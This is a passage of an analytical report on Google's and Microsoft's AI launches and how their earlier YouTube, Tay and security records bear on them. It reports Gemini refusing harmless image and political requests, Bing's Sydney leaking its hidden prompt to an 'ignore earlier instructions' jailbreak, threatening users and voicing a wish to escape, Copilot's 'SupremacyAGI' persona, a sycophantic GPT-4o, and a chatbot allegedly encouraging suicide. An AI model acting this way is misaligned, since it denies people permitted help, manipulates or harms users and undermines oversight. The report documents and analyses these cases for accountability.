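Critics who say they foresaw Google's AI troubles usually point to YouTube, especially in the 2010s, when they believe its recommendations led viewers towards conspiracy theories and the far right. The two predictions about Google are more specific. One is that it would release AI products under competitive pressure and narrow them after an outcry. The other is that it would relax its content rules when political pressure shifted.

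### A billion hours a day

In its early years YouTube promoted whatever was popular, and later whatever people clicked on. YouTube has since explained that clicks didn't show whether people had found what they wanted. Someone looking for highlights of a tennis match, for example, would click on a promising title and find a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, the minutes a person spends on a video, to the reactions its software tries to predict. Views immediately fell by 20%, which the company accepted.

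Watch time also suited the advertising business, because longer viewing left room for more ads. YouTube's managers set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day, according to an April 2019 Bloomberg investigation that the Daily Herald also ran as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. The site was a third of the way there when Susan Wojcicki took over in 2014, and it reached the goal in October 2016. Someone at a conference asked Paul Covington, an engineer who co-wrote a paper on the ranking software, how his team decided what to aim for. He answered that the product managers named a metric and the engineers increased it.

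Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left, and several described warnings that the company did not act on. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had suggested keeping videos that came close to breaking the rules on the site but no longer recommending them. YouTube rejected the idea. In early 2018 an employee grouped far-right videos into an imaginary category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sport and gaming. That February, after a video calling victims of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors" reached YouTube's trending page, policy staff suggested limiting the page to vetted news sources, but managers refused. One former executive said that lawyers had advised staff outside the moderation teams not to look for bad videos, because knowing about them could weaken the company's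 legal position.

Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some had left because of the problem they were describing. YouTube disputed their account. Its spokeswoman said that the company had spent two years on content problems, had made more than 30 policy changes in 2018 and had used a measure of "responsibility" in its recommendations since 2017, though she would not fully describe the measure. The company has also said that its software kept racy or violent videos out of recommendations from 2011. When it demoted tabloid-style videos, it says, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that result is typical, safety and growth conflicted less than the former employees believed, but YouTube chose which experiment to publish, so it may not be.

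The investigation reported that in October 2017 Wojcicki proposed paying video makers according to engagement instead of the advertisements on their own videos. The plan, which staff called Project Bean, would probably have made outrage more profitable, and one person who worked on it thought the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones might have become one of the site's best-paid stars. Sundar Pichai, the Google chief executive who later approved Bard, turned it down. Two people said he worried, among other things, that it would show viewers more of what they already believed, while a third said the payment scheme was too complicated. Google's record therefore includes at least one refusal of a risky plan as well as the warnings that managers ignored.

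On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, flat-earth videos and false claims about the 11 September attacks. The videos would stay up and might still be recommended to channel subscribers. Zunger had proposed more or less the same policy more than two years earlier. Kelleher (2019), in *YouTube to Tweak Its Runaway Recommendation Engine*, noted that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on where the recommendations led.

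That December, YouTube reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* that American watch time of such content from "non-subscribed recommendations" had fallen by 70% on average between January 2019 and a four-week period in September and October. The figure covers only views that began with a recommendation from a channel the viewer did not subscribe to, so it omits views by subscribers and views that began with a search or an outside link. YouTube's own evaluators and software decide which videos count as borderline, and any they miss appear in neither total. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, observed that nobody had independently checked the claim against people's actual viewing.

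### Did the recommender radicalise people?

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) did most to quantify the accusation, in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. They sorted political channels into three groups of increasing extremity: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of podcasters and academics who discuss contentious subjects; the "Alt-lite", who flirt with white-nationalist ideas while disowning them; and the openly white-nationalist Alt-right. The final version of the study covers 330,925 videos on 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. VentureBeat, reporting on the first version in August 2019, gave 360 channels and 79 million comments.

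The researchers followed individual commenters from year to year. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder groups. Never more than 6% had started from the mainstream media channels tracked for comparison. This is good evidence that people moved, but the study provides much less evidence about whether YouTube's software moved them. Simulated viewers who began on an Alt-lite channel and followed five recommended channels reached an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time. When they followed recommended videos instead, the figure was about 0.05%. The team collected these recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube had begun its changes, and without any viewing history. They declined to make "bold claims" about the recommender.

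Later teams tried to supply the missing viewing history. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 automated browsers. Each was assigned a political slant, from very left to very right, and watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with that slant. The researchers then recorded YouTube's homepage suggestions and followed the chain of suggested videos. The first homepage suggestion matched the slant 58% of the time for very-left browsers and 65.5% for very-right ones. Suggestions did not become meaningfully more extreme further down the chain, though a growing share came from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels.

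That share never passed 2.5%, yet 36% of the browsers met at least one such suggestion, by the abstract's count (the body of the paper says "over 32%"). The two numbers are compatible, because small chances accumulate. If each suggestion had an independent 2.5% chance of being problematic, the chance of meeting at least one in eighteen would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{18} \approx 0.37.$$

A critic can quote the 36% and YouTube the 2.5%, and neither would be misreporting the study.

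In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) studied what people would have watched without the recommender. They used the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of them from a group that watched mostly far-right news. Four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that all four had identical histories on YouTube. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three only followed recommendations, choosing the top suggestion beside the video, a random one from the same list or a random one from the homepage. On average, these three watched less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When an account switched from far-right to moderate news, far-right suggestions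 almost disappeared from beside the video within about 30 videos, but they lasted longer on the homepage.

On average, the recommender's suggestions were milder than what these people chose for themselves. But almost any mixture of suggestions would be milder for someone who already watches a great deal of far-right news. Concern about radicalisation is mostly about people who do not yet watch such material, and the experiment included only 32 histories of centrist viewers. For them, the gap between the recommender and their own choices was small.

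In one of two studies of real users, Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. A small group with high levels of racial or gender resentment did nearly all the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, which lend discredited views some legitimacy. Many of them subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Of the people who did not already subscribe to such channels, 3% watched a video from one because YouTube had recommended it. The researchers called this a lower bound and added that susceptible viewers might have been radicalised before 2019.

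Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a test of YouTube's recommendations on 527 users in the autumn of 2020. Each user followed a fixed rule for twenty steps, such as always clicking the third suggestion, rather than choosing videos freely. Fourteen of them, about 3%, ended up with suggestions that were both narrow and extreme. Suggestions drifted slightly to the right for users of all political leanings. The researchers could not tell whether the software favoured conservative videos or YouTube had more of them.

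| Study | Who followed the recommendations | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Simulated viewers with no history | May–July 2019 | Alt-right channels reachable, rarely |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,181 real users, choosing freely | July–December 2020 | 3% of non-subscribers watched through a recommendation |
| Brookings | 527 real users, clicking by rule | Autumn 2020 | About 3% in rabbit holes, slight drift to the right |
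| Haroon and colleagues | 100,000 trained browsers | Before August 2022 | At most 2.5% problematic, met by about a third |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Copies of 125 real users | Histories from October 2021 on | Less partisan than the users' own choices |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. If a viewer of ordinary news gets one far-right suggestion in forty and ignores it, Haroon's team would record an encounter. Chen's team would also log the suggestion but leave the viewer out of its 3%, which counts only people who went on to watch. Hosseinmardi's team would average the suggestion with the thirty-nine mild ones and compare the result with the viewer's own choices, so it would hardly register. Reviewers then have to combine such results. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, lists seven studies of extremist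 videos, six of which implicated the recommender. One of the six found that extremist videos could be within two clicks of official counter-extremism films. This is a reasonable concern, but it doesn't show that viewers make those two clicks.

Even the choice of scale can affect the answer. Most American work places videos on a left-to-right scale, but *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, points out that such a scale cannot separate a bias towards one side from a bias towards whatever is far from the mainstream. People who are shown a video are also not necessarily persuaded by it. The experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found only small short-term changes in opinion.

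More importantly here, all the recommendations in these five studies date from after January 2019, when YouTube changed the software. The accusation concerns roughly 2012 to 2018, and nobody outside the company has the recommendations from those years. The studies are consistent with YouTube having been a powerful radicaliser in 2016 and nearly harmless by 2020, but also with it never having been very powerful. A forecaster in January 2023 therefore could not have said with any confidence that Google had built a dangerous product. They could have said, based on the accounts of former staff, that YouTube's managers heard warnings, put growth first and acted after bad press.

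### The election rule

The second prediction concerns content rules, and YouTube's rule on election fraud is the obvious example. On 9 December 2020, a day after the deadline for American states to settle disputes over their results, YouTube announced in *Supporting the 2020 US election* (2020) that it would remove new videos claiming that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. Enforcement was patchy, and more than a week later the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2020) found many such videos still on the site.

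YouTube dropped the rule on 2 June 2023. Its statement, *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023), said that the company had removed tens of thousands of videos in two years, and that this had curbed some misinformation but might also restrict political speech without much reducing the risk of violence. YouTube kept its rules against misleading people about how to vote. When Axios asked how the company had reached its judgement about violence, a spokesperson referred the outlet back to the statement (*YouTube reverses misinformation policy to allow U.S. election denialism*, 2023). Republicans had taken control of the House of Representatives that January, and its Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed Alphabet, Google's parent, over content moderation. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but also with the company's own explanation.

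The pressure was plainer in September 2025, when Alphabet's lawyers told the same committee that creators whose channels YouTube had closed under its expired COVID-19 and election rules could come back, according to CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*. In their letter, the lawyers praised "conservative voices" and accused Biden administration officials of pressing the company to remove videos that broke no rule. Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that this account was far from the established facts and cited testimony from Alphabet's own employees. The offer was modest. Under the pilot that YouTube opened that October, a banned creator can apply for a new channel at least a year after losing the old one, but does not get the old subscribers back, and YouTube can reject the application.

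Only the adoption of the rule falls within YouTube's platform record, which ends when Bard opened in March 2023. YouTube abandoned the rule 73 days later. The reversals happened alongside Google's AI conduct and may share a cause with it, but they could not have foreshadowed it.

### Bard, and the chatbot Google kept back

Google had a capable chatbot well before it offered one to the public. It demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021 but kept it almost entirely in-house, which is reportedly why the founders of Character.AI left. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more conservatively, CNBC reported. The New York Times reported later that month that managers had declared a "code red".

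Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft unveiled Bing Chat. Its promotional material included a Bard answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Journalists and astronomers noticed the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's market value fell by about 100 billion dollars that day. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain, calling it an experiment.

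In April, Bloomberg published messages in which employees had begged the company to wait. One called Bard a pathological liar. Another called it "worse than useless" in a note that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. Testers had found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and its advice on scuba diving to injury or death. Bloomberg also reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled her own staff's risk assessment, which had concluded that Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who had approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and warnings. On 10 May, Google opened Bard to 180 countries.

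The Bard episode most resembles the YouTube described in Bloomberg's 2019 investigation, because in both cases staff objected and managers went ahead. But neither prediction about Google mentions ignored warnings, and a company with more than 150,000 employees and lively internal message boards will nearly always have someone on record opposing a launch, even one that goes well.

### Images of people

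On 1 February 2024, Google gave its chatbot Bard the ability to generate images, a week before renaming it Gemini. By about 20 February, users were sharing images it had made from historical prompts, including Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms, and critics accused Google of political bias. On 22 February, the company stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, explained the fault the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users all over the world might ask for a picture of someone walking a dog, for example. The tuning made no exception for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. Over time the model had also become too cautious, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Pichai told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable".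 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature back within a few weeks. Google began restoring images of people on 28 August, 188 days after pausing them, with a newer model that was available first to paying subscribers and in English.

YouTube's history does not obviously foreshadow Gemini's image problem. YouTube's managers had been accused of doing too little about bad content, whereas the people who tuned Gemini had tried to prevent stereotyped pictures and overcorrected. Both groups failed to check ordinary cases. Anyone who had typed a dozen historical prompts into Gemini before release would have found the problem.

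### Glue on pizza

Google launched AI Overviews in American search on 14 May 2024, after volunteers had tried an earlier version for a year. Within about nine days people were sharing its worst answers, including advice to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on and to eat at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on the forum Reddit, and the rock advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion that a geology firm had reprinted on its site.

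Liz Reid, the head of search, wrote in an account published on 30 May that some of the screenshots were fake. Some of the real errors, she wrote, came from odd questions that hardly anyone had asked before and on which the web had little serious material. She said Google had made more than a dozen changes, including limiting satire and forum posts as sources, showing no overview for some kinds of question, and tightening its limits on health questions. She also wrote that content breaking Google's policies had appeared on fewer than one in seven million of the distinct searches that produced an overview. A wrong answer about pizza doesn't necessarily break a content policy, so the figure gives little idea of how often AI Overviews was mistaken.

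The model had summarised its sources fairly faithfully, and the fault lay largely in its choice of pages. YouTube had dealt with a similar problem years earlier. From 2017 it ranked news and information by the authority of the source, on the grounds that accuracy matters more there than engagement. The search division also had long-standing guidelines for judging sources, so Google already knew how to assess them. Google kept AI Overviews available, expanding it to six more countries by 15 August and to more than a hundred countries in total that October.

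Later disputes were more serious. In November 2024 a graduate student in Michigan who had asked for homework help received a reply from Gemini that included the words "please die". Google called the reply nonsensical, said it violated company policies and promised to prevent similar ones. A year later Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, a small Google model meant for developers, had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within days, saying it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions, but kept it available to developers by other routes.

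On 2 January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had given misleading health advice. The summaries' figures for normal liver blood tests, for example, ignored age and sex, and could lead a seriously ill person to think they were well. Google replied that most of its summaries were accurate and linked to reputable sources. By 11 January it had removed the summaries for some of the liver searches, but the Guardian found that slightly different wordings still produced them. Publishers also complained that the summaries used their work and took away their readers. Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025, and the European Commission opened a competition investigation that December. Google answered that AI Overviews sent people to a wider variety of sites.

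### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. On 4 March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google in a federal court in California. He alleges that over several weeks Gemini led his son to believe that it was sentient and was his wife, sent him on imaginary missions, including one near Miami's airport that could have hurt other people, and finally encouraged him to end his life. Google expressed sympathy and said Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It said Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, but conceded that its models are not perfect.

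Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can give out a hotline number and then go back to the story it was telling. Whether Gemini did so is for the court to decide from the transcripts.

Of the accusations against Google's AI, this is the closest to the old accusation against YouTube. The complaint alleges that Google designed Gemini to stay in character and to increase engagement through emotional dependence. YouTube had a written engagement target. If the lawsuit uncovered a comparable target for time spent with Gemini, that would be diagnostic evidence in the sense used here, because many firms make chatbots that fail in a crisis, but fewer would be found repeating a particular metric. The allegation alone does not establish that such a target existed.

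| Episode | Launch | Outcry | Rollback | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 21 March 2023 | 41 days before launch | None | Open to 180 countries on day 50 |
| Gemini's images of people | 1 February 2024 | About day 19 | Day 21, complete | Back 188 days later, first for subscribers |
| AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | About day 9 | Narrower by day 16 | Six more countries on day 93 |
| AI Overviews on liver tests | 14 May 2024 | Day 598 | By day 607, some searches only | Still shown for some similar wordings |
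| Gavalas lawsuit | 21 March 2023, as Bard | Day 1,079 | No withdrawal | Gemini stayed available |

### Hasty release or prompt correction

The first prediction was fairly accurate. Gemini's images fit it closely. AI Overviews also fits, except that Google had tested it on volunteers for a year, which one would not expect before a panicked launch. Bard fits only the first half, because competitive pressure clearly prompted its release but Google expanded access after the outcry. Google's AI products that caused no comparable scandal, such as NotebookLM, a research assistant released in 2023, count against the prediction, though critics rarely consider them.

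However, the prediction was modeled on Google Buzz and could have been made without YouTube's history. Other firms without YouTube's past have done much the same with AI. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025. Apple, which runs no social network, suspended its AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after they garbled headlines. YouTube was a bad guide to how quickly Google would correct AI Overviews. More than two years passed between Zunger's proposal and the borderline rule, so a forecaster who relied on YouTube would have expected Google to leave AI Overviews alone for years and dispute that there was a problem.

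Google's defenders can therefore read the same table as a record of responsible correction. Once the Gemini pictures spread, Google stopped the feature within about two days, explained what had gone wrong and kept the feature off for half a year, well past the date Hassabis had given. They can add that Google held LaMDA back for eighteen months when it could have been first. This is a reasonable defence of how Google corrects its products, but a weaker one of how it releases them. Its caution about LaMDA lasted only until a rival's chatbot succeeded, when Google had more to lose by waiting although the risks of chatbots had not changed. Pichai's refusal of Project Bean fits the same explanation, since no competitor was pressuring him in 2017. If so, market pressure at a given moment would predict Google's launches better than anything in YouTube's history.

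The second prediction is much harder to believe. YouTube did relax its rules as the political climate changed, but the prediction is about AI, where the evidence is thin and mixed. On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, Google dropped a pledge from its AI principles not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools, citing international competition and the need for democracies to lead in AI. That pledge covered what Google would build and sell, not what Gemini could say. On political speech, Gemini was if anything stricter than YouTube. Google began limiting Gemini's answers about elections before the 2024 votes. In March 2025, nearly two years after YouTube stopped removing claims of a stolen election, TechCrunch found that Gemini was still declining some basic political questions, including who the president was.

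## Microsoft: from Tay to Bing's Sydney, and from security failures to Recall

Tay is directly relevant to Bing Chat, while Microsoft's much longer history of security trouble in Windows and its online services is relevant to Recall and to the Copilot assistants that read people's email. A forecaster in January 2023 could have predicted that Microsoft would again release a poorly tested chatbot, that it had learned from Tay and would not, or that it would fix security faults in its AI products only after outsiders exposed them.

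### Sixteen hours of Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old woman, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Fortune (2016) reported at launch that Microsoft promised Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its language to each person. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017), the bot also used people's replies to refine its general model of conversation.

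Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan soon organised to feed Tay racist and antisemitic remarks. An easier method was to ask Tay to repeat a sentence, which let a user post a slur under Microsoft's name. Some of the worst posts were copied this way and involved no learning, while others were Tay's own, such as a reply that the Holocaust was made up. Microsoft never explained how Tay worked in enough detail for outsiders to tell how much of the damage came from each kind of post. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours, by which time it had posted more than 95,000 tweets, or roughly a hundred a minute, too many for any team to check by hand.

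Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, published an apology two days after the launch, according to Vanian (2016), *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. In the apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that the team had stress-tested Tay and run studies with varied groups of users. He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this particular coordinated attack, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the bot posted about drugs before going offline again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

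### Sydney in long conversations

Microsoft was more careful about who could use Bing Chat, opening it on 7 February 2023 to people from a waiting list. Within about a day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, and it printed its system prompt, which gave its code name as Sydney and forbade it to reveal the name. Other users shared stranger replies. When one asked for showings of the new *Avatar* film, Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and told him that he had not been a good user.

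The best-known exchange was with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, on 14 February. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). The conversation lasted about two hours, and its length probably contributed to the chatbot's behaviour.

A chatbot of this kind keeps a conversation only as text, and it generates each reply by continuing from the system prompt and everything written since. Microsoft's instructions are a large part of that text in a short exchange but a small part after two hours. By then the model is mostly continuing from the user's provocations and its own earlier answers, so one odd reply makes another more likely.

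Microsoft's own explanation was similar. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week, the company wrote that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft added that most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting, and that 71% of ratings on Bing's AI-powered answers were positive.

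On 17 February, ten days after launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, though the total was so large that this was still many conversations. The five-turn limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble. Microsoft then raised it to six turns and let users choose between a precise, a balanced and a creative tone. On 4 May Microsoft (2023) abolished the waiting list.

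Limiting the length of conversations could work for Bing because the chatbot discarded the text when each one ended. A limit would have done little for Tay, which could repeat one user's phrase to another and needed only one turn to copy a slur. Bing's only way to learn about itself between conversations was to search the web. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published its hidden rules. When he asked Bing about himself, it found what he had posted and called him a threat to its security.

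| | Tay | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Access at launch | Anyone on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe | People from a waiting list |
| Model | Microsoft's own | OpenAI's, with Microsoft's search and instructions |
| Known warning before launch | None | Complaint on Microsoft's support forum, 23 November 2022 |
| What went wrong | Users fed it abuse, which it posted in public | Long private chats turned hostile or romantic |
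| First restriction | Withdrawal after about 16 hours | Five turns per conversation on day 10 |
| Afterwards | Brief accidental return a week later | Open to all on day 86 |

### Did Microsoft repeat Tay or learn from it?

The complaint on the support forum is the best evidence that Microsoft had not learned enough. A week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot. According to Mollman, when Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen and that "you are irrelevant and doomed". Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who drew attention to the post, said the Microsoft representative who answered seemed not to know what Gupta was talking about. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Microsoft did not comment on them but confirmed that it had been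 testing an earlier Sydney in India.

When Roose asked about his exchange with Sydney, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but if Gupta's account is accurate, Microsoft had already discovered the problem outside the lab, eleven weeks before launch. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that he had at first taken the exchange for a hoax, because the alternative was that the company knew and went ahead anyway. Schmidt's observation about the puzzled representative suggests that the complaint may instead never have reached the people who set the launch date.

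Microsoft was also racing Google. On launch day, Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against hurrying its model into Bing. Microsoft's reported tests of GPT-4 in India without clearance from the joint safety board fit the same pattern of haste.

Scott called Tay a catalysing event for Microsoft on the podcast Hard Fork that February, and said the company had to solve a long list of problems to avoid similar mistakes. He was an executive describing his own firm during a launch, but some of Microsoft's actions support his account. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) dates the first draft of the company's AI principles to 2016, the year of Tay, and their adoption to 2018. Tay's successor Zo, which ran from late 2016 to 2019, mostly refused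 to discuss politics or religion. In June 2022 Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that claimed to read people's emotions from their faces. No scandal forced it to, and it would probably have kept selling the software if it had learned nothing.

Microsoft also had staff to carry out these procedures, but fewer after the launch. In March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, had eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the principles. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules.

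Neither prediction fits Bing Chat cleanly. If Microsoft had learned from Tay, it would have tested the chatbot properly before launch and contained problems within days, but it only did the latter. The prediction of another poorly tested chatbot comes closer, yet Microsoft had tested versions of Sydney on the public for more than two years and failed to act on at least one result. Once Gupta's post was on its own website, Microsoft could hardly say that it had not foreseen Sydney's rudeness, as Lee could say of the attack on Tay in 2016.

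A forecaster who relied on Tay would have expected trolls to get Bing to make racist statements, and would have recommended stronger filters on slurs and no learning from users. Bing did not learn from users in that way, and its main trouble came from hour-long conversations with curious journalists and students. Tay did suggest that Microsoft would release a product with too little attention to people who would push it for fun. But someone who had never heard of Tay could have made the same forecast from Lee Luda or from Galactica, a model that wrote scientific text, which Meta withdrew in November 2022, three days after putting it online.

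Unwanted personas continued to appear after Microsoft limited conversation length. In February 2024 users found a prompt that made Copilot, the renamed Bing Chat, answer as "SupremacyAGI" and demand worship. Around the same time Bloomberg reported that Copilot had told a user who said he had post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether he lived or died. Microsoft blamed prompts written to bypass its safeguards, and strengthened its filters. That explanation fits some of the cases, but Lee had promised eight years earlier to anticipate hostile prompts.

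### Security before features, twice

Gates had promised to put security first long before Tay. In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's server software. On 15 January 2002 Gates sent every employee a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed it in full. He told staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". He wanted software to be as dependable as electricity or the telephone.

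The Register was unimpressed, pointing out that Gates had praised a change to the email program Outlook that Microsoft had made only after years of public humiliation. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) was more constructive. It treated trust as something Microsoft would have to earn and proposed ways to judge the company's progress.

Microsoft made progress on security. It planned to have about 7,000 programmers stop writing new code for all of February 2002 and take security training instead, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the New York Times. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) reports that in 2003 the company began releasing its fixes together on a fixed day each month, known as Patch Tuesday. It also developed the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of steps that every product team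 has to follow, and published it in 2008. One step is threat modelling, in which a team lists the ways an attacker could abuse a design before building it.

The celebratory anniversary page includes a sober assessment from James Forshaw, an outside researcher who had spent years finding faults in Windows. He thought exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than in 2002, but that there were more places to look for them. By then Microsoft, which had promised to build secure software, was also running much of the world's email.

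In May 2023 a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal panel that investigated, describes how they did it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

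When someone signs in to an online mailbox, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that the mail server accepts because it was signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of those keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021, and could use it to sign their own tokens. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made the servers for businesses and governments accept it too. The key belonged to the sign-in system that grew out of Passport. In August 2002, seven months after Gates's memo, Microsoft had settled a federal complaint about its security claims for Passport.

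The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft. Its staff had written an alert that relied on a detailed access log available only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the key had got out, and at the time of the review it still did not know. It published a probable cause in September 2023 and admitted to the board in November that the account was wrong, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

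The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, so the fault was not simply the industry's. It recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider prioritizing security work over new features until they had made substantial improvements.

The theft began in May 2023, so none of this could have informed a forecast that January. But several of the errors were older, including Microsoft's delay in retiring the key and its failure to spot a compromised laptop from a company it had acquired, both dating from 2021. The board was describing habits that already existed when Bing Chat launched, although few outsiders could have known how bad they were.

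After the review, Microsoft expanded the Secure Future Initiative, a programme it had announced in November 2023. On 3 May 2024 Nadella wrote to staff that if security conflicted with another priority they should "do security", even if this meant delaying new features. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. By that September it said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme, and it later moved the service that signs consumer passes onto better-protected machines. Nadella's instruction closely resembled one that Gates had given 22 years earlier, which had not had a lasting effect.

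The programme has not prevented further breaches. In July 2025 hackers broke into several hundred servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, by bypassing a patch the company had released earlier that month.

### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024, seventeen days after Nadella sent his memo. It was for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of laptops due to go on sale on 18 June. Every few seconds, if the screen had changed, Windows would take a snapshot, and software on the laptop would extract the text into a searchable database. Microsoft stressed that the snapshots never left the computer. But Recall would be on by default, and Microsoft warned in its documentation that the feature would not hide passwords or bank details.

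Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had once worked at Microsoft, got Recall running before the laptops went on sale. He found that it kept its database as an ordinary file in the user's folder. Windows encrypted the disk, but the text was readable once the user had signed in. Criminals already use programs that run under a victim's account and copy saved passwords, and these could also have copied months of what the victim had read or typed.

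In early June Alexander Hagenah, another researcher, published TotalRecall, a small tool that copied the database and searched it for useful items. Forshaw, who by then worked at Google, showed that a program could bypass the files' permissions without administrator rights. Microsoft had spent well over a decade teaching other companies threat modelling, which is meant to catch this sort of fault. Windows Central reported that Microsoft had kept Recall out of its public testing programme to keep it a surprise, so the outsiders who usually try Windows features early had no chance to object.

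On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that users would need a face scan, a fingerprint or a PIN to open it. On 13 June it dropped Recall from the launch. The same day its president, Brad Smith, told a committee of the House of Representatives that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the review board had identified.

Microsoft described a thorough redesign in September. Recall would keep its keys in a security chip and process its data in a sealed area of memory that other programs cannot read, even with administrator rights. It would try to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users could uninstall it. David Weston, the Windows security chief who presented the design, had written on the 2022 anniversary page that good security is a by-product of good engineering, though the first version of Recall had come from the same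 division.

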